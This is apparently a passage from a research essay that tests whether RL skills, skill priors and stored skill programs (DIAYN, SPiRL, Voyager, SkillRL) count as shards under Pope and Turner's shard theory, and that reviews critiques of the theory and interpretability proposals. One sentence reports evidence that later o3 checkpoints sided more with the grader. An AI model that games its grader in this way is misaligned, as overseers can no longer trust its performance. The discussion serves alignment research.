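The skills also fail the choice test. Only one code is active at a time, so a skill for going north never competes with one for going east. On the outcome test, a skill may correct its course after a push, but its only inputs are the state and the code, so it can't respond when the destination loses value unless the state includes that value.

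The history test is less clear. Each skill has a history of reinforcement, because training strengthened the computations behind it for leading to pseudo-reward, but this does not by itself make it a shard. The program drew the code at random, whatever the state, and all the reinforcement for skill 3 came while code 3 was already in force. Training could therefore teach the network what to do under code 3, but not where to begin skill 3. Training also reinforced the skill for being recognisable. Reaching the north earned pseudo-reward only because the discriminator associated the north with that code.

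A defender of shard theory could reply that the code is part of the context, since Pope and Turner define a circuit's context as the inputs that reach it, wherever they come from. On that reading, code 3 activates the circuit for skill 3, but this activation doesn't show how the agent responds to its situation. If a controller computes the code from the state, however, the situation determines which skill runs, and a shard theorist could reasonably treat the controller and the skill together as the unit. The controller would then supply the trigger and the influence on choice, and the skill would supply the competence.

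### Being optimal for a reward and pursuing it

Each skill at the mutual-information optimum is optimal for some reward, and it is tempting to infer that the skill pursues that reward.

The world with three rooms and six buttons shows why this doesn't follow. The skill "aim at 1" spends 80 per cent of its time in room 1 and 10 per cent in each of the others. Suppose one task values the three rooms at 5, 4 and 2, and another values them at 5, 2 and 4. The skill earns 0.8 × 5 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.6 on either task, and no other button does better. If button 1 jams, an agent pursuing the first reward should switch to "avoid 3", and an agent pursuing the second should switch to "avoid 2". The skill always presses button 1, so it contains no preference between rooms 2 and 3. Either reward fits its behaviour while the button works, but the two rewards imply different choices once it jams.

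A related argument is based on training instead of mathematics. LawrenceC, who wrote a summary of shard theory, argues that if training selects strongly enough for agents that do well on some measure, it should produce agents that care about something like that measure. As training covers more kinds of tasks, fewer substitutes for the measure will fit all of them. The evidence that later o3 checkpoints sided more with the grader gives this argument some support.

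A reply in the same discussion describes a hypothetical glitch that would give AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft, a million points for a precise sequence of 300 actions. Training would almost certainly never reinforce that sequence, because it can only adjust the network based on actions the program has tried. An agent can therefore earn high reward during training while ignoring a much higher reward elsewhere. Which argument applies depends on how the agent was trained and what it can represent.

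One could test whether a DIAYN skill pursues recognisability by swapping the discriminator's labels, so that "north" earned pseudo-reward under a different code. A skill that pursued recognisability would change direction if it could detect the swap. A frozen DIAYN skill would not, because neither the discriminator nor the pseudo-reward is among its inputs.

### Skill priors resemble habits

SPiRL's skill prior passes the activation and choice tests more clearly, because the state determines which skills the prior makes more probable, and this influences the controller's choice.

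The prior does not respond to devaluation, however. Take the earlier example of the robot holding a kettle, with a prior of 0.80 for lifting and α at 0.5, but suppose that sweeping and pushing earn nothing while the reward for lifting changes. If the controller has time to adapt fully, it lifts this often:

| Reward for lifting | Probability of lifting |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 0 | 80% |
| −0.5 | 60% |
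| −1 | 35% |

Even when lifting loses half a point and the alternatives lose nothing, the robot still lifts most of the time. SPiRL adjusts α during training, so a real controller could depart further from the prior. The controller responds to the loss of value, but the prior probability of lifting stays at 0.80 because people in the recordings often lifted kettles. The prior is similar to a habit in that the situation activates a tendency that doesn't depend on what the result is now worth.

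Under the history test, SPiRL's prior is not a shard in Pope and Turner's sense, because SPiRL learns it from recordings without rewards. Pope and Turner acknowledge that people also acquire values by imitation, but their basic account leaves this out. PARROT is an intermediate case because its training data contained only successful attempts, and discarding failures selects behaviour by its results, much as reinforcement does.

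A skill prior is therefore a reasonable but weak candidate for a motivational unit. It changes which course of action the agent takes, but nothing suggests that it represents an outcome as worth reaching.

### Programs and instructions

A Voyager program for mining stone shows why the outcome test has to treat moving an outcome and devaluing it separately. The program explores until it finds stone nearby, so it can still find stone that has been moved. But it doesn't check whether the agent still needs stone, so it mines eight blocks when another program calls it even if the stone is no longer useful.

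A stored program fails the activation test because GPT-4 or another program has to call it. Retrieval complicates the choice test, because the text of a retrieved program can affect the plan GPT-4 writes. In SkillsBench, some instructions led agents away from a better approach, so stored text can change what an agent does. That influence still depends on how the language model interprets the text.

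Some systems store the conditions for using a skill more explicitly. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) describes Zetema, a system for scientific research that stores each skill with a trigger, an operation to consider, its expected effect, and the evidence needed to confirm that effect. For example, a skill might activate when several hypotheses make the same prediction for every current measurement, and propose a new measurement. This comes close to passing the activation test, but the entry only proposes an operation, and it records the expected effect without recording how much that effect is worth.

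In SayCan, which Jiang and colleagues discuss, a robot scores each skill by how relevant it is to an instruction and how feasible it is in the current situation. Moving a cup out of reach could change which skill the robot chooses because picking up the cup becomes less feasible, even if the robot has no preference for the cup.

A library can also keep a history of reinforcement outside the network, as SELM does with its utility scores. In the earlier example, the more useful skill outranked the more relevant one by 0.72 to 0.48. If the useful skill then stopped earning reward, its score would fall to 0.53 after one update and 0.41 after the next, so it would keep its lead until the second update. Without new results, its score would not change. In this respect SELM's ranking behaves like the model-free controller, although a language model may still detect that a retrieved skill no longer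 suits the task.

### Libraries trained together with the model

SkillRL is harder to classify, because training adjusts the model while skills are in its prompt. The model could learn only to follow retrieved instructions more accurately, which would be a competence. Reinforcement could also build a trigger into the network, so that the model starts a procedure whenever it meets a certain kind of task, even without the instructions.

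Removing the library after training would help distinguish these possibilities. If the model still chose the same procedure over an equally feasible alternative, the tendency would be in its weights. Researchers could then make the procedure's result worthless, without letting the model practise, and see whether its choice changed. For comparison, they could give an untrained model the same library and training history as text, as in Schulz and Scheuber's told copy.

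Until someone runs such an experiment, the design of these systems supports the following inferences:

| Unit | Activation | Choice | Outcome | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN skill | A code selects it | No influence | No response to lost value | Reinforced for being recognisable |
| SPiRL's skill prior | The state activates it | Favours some skills | No response to lost value | Learned by imitation |
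| Voyager program | A caller runs it | Possible, through the prompt | May follow a moved target, but not a loss of value | Kept after a successful run |
| Skill trained into a model with its library | Possible | Possible | Untested | Reinforced for success on tasks |

### Is shard theory more than a new name?

Whether a triggered skill counts as a subshard depends on how strictly the term is defined. A door-opening skill that was triggered by the sight of a door and competed with other actions could meet Pope and Turner's broad definition, even if the agent had no desire to be in the next room. They accept this, and estimate that most shards are optimisers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is.

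One objection is that shard theory's vocabulary mostly renames options, which are smaller policies that a higher-level controller activates and that reinforcement can improve. One reader noted that Sutton, Precup and Singh had already described these. Another critic argued that most of shard theory's correct claims had appeared earlier, in research on prediction in the brain and on minds with several parts, and that the new terms make this research harder to find.

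Options and shards overlap, but they differ in how selection works. A controller selects an option, while a shard is supposed to steer the agent toward certain plans when the situation activates it. This difference would matter if researchers could find it in a network. But if the controller and the options were parts of one network, it might be hard to tell which description was correct.

A second objection is that shard theory is too vague to test. One critic said it was just the common assumption that neural networks are sets of heuristics, not a hypothesis, and that it leaves out the most interesting question, which is how rational agents arise from collections of shards. Alex Turner replied that people who call networks "heuristics" usually picture shallow statistical rules, whereas shard theory is about how interlocking heuristics gradually build intelligence. Turner agreed that the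 account of this process has a substantial gap.

Turner has said that calling shard theory a "theory" may have been a mistake, but maintains that it makes informal predictions. If an agent learns to solve mazes whose exit is always red and on the right, Turner expects it to develop separate tendencies to go right and to approach red things, and to act on each competently when the situation calls for it. The later maze experiments with cheese fit this prediction, though a single rule could also explain the agent's choices.

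Pope and Turner argue that their account rules out some claims, such as that tall sunflowers make people timid, because no past reinforcement would have produced such a shard. A reader replied that one could imagine a history in which people came to associate nature with timidity and sunflowers with nature. Without an independent record of what was reinforced, the theory can fit too many results.

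One observation against shard theory is that rats deprived of salt become attracted to cues that predict extremely salty water. Turner conceded that built-in mechanisms predict this better than a version of shard theory based only on learning from rewards and predictions. This is a devaluation experiment in reverse, since the outcome gains value and the behaviour changes to match.

A more precise prediction came from a discussion of the cheese maze. A reader offered an even bet that a network trained with Dreamer V3, a more advanced learning algorithm, would get the cheese more than 90 per cent of the time in new mazes. Turner would have been somewhat surprised by a result above 90 per cent and very surprised by one above 99, but added that the result would not greatly help or hurt shard theory as applied to language models.

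### Looking for shards in a network

Beren Millidge, in *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory*, interprets shards as loosely connected subnetworks, each of which produces a behaviour that earned reward in the past. A subnetwork becomes more active when the current state resembles the states that led to reward. Active subnetworks then compete through a function such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. If one adds 2 to the score for going left and another adds 1 to the score for going right, the agent goes left with probability e² ÷ (e² + e), or 73 per cent.

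Millidge describes two alternatives. The circuits might all be too entangled to separate, so that each reward slightly changes the whole network. Or the network might first choose an abstract action, such as eating a lollipop, and then translate it into muscle movements, in which case any separate units would be competing interpretations of the scene.

The second alternative closely resembles a controller that chooses among DIAYN's skills. If Millidge's reading is right, the design of such an agent prevents its skills from being shards, because the controller makes its choice before a skill begins. Millidge found mixed evidence on whether networks have separable parts. Circuits in image-recognition networks seemed tightly intertwined, while language models appeared to contain more independent ones. Hardly anyone had examined large networks trained by reinforcement learning.

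Millidge also said that much of shard theory seems to reinvent behaviourism, the school of psychology that explains behaviour mainly by past rewards and punishments. A reply called behaviourism wrong and importantly different from shard theory. The devaluation results show why the difference matters, because a rat that stops pressing for a spoiled pellet is using knowledge of the outcome, which a simple link between stimulus and response can't supply.

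Jacob Drori, in *Operationalizing the definition of a shard*, proposes looking at the changes that training makes to a network. Each round of reinforcement learning produces an update Δθ, a list of small changes to all the weights. A sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs data from a few reusable components, would learn to approximate each update as

Δθ ≈ Σ fᵢ dᵢ,

where each dᵢ is a fixed pattern of weight changes and most of the numbers fᵢ are zero. Drori suggests calling each pattern dᵢ a shard. Two updates count as similar reinforcement if they use the same pattern, and one update may use several.

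Drori has not carried this out, and names three practical problems. Storing enough updates takes a lot of memory. The autoencoder would be enormous, since 1,000 patterns for a model with 7 billion weights would contain 7 trillion numbers. A few patterns also may not be enough to reconstruct an update. Researchers could reduce the storage problem by studying only some of the weights or training the autoencoder alongside the model, and could shrink the autoencoder by compressing its patterns. Drori also cites evidence that reinforcement learning changes relatively few of a language model's weights, which may make the third problem less serious.

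The proposal would give the history test something definite to measure, but would not settle the other tests. In DIAYN, all the experience from one episode belongs to a single code. If the researchers computed updates separately for each code, the autoencoder might find one pattern per skill and label every skill a shard, even though a random draw activated it each time. To find out whether a pattern had its own trigger, they would have to vary the situation while holding the code fixed or removing it.
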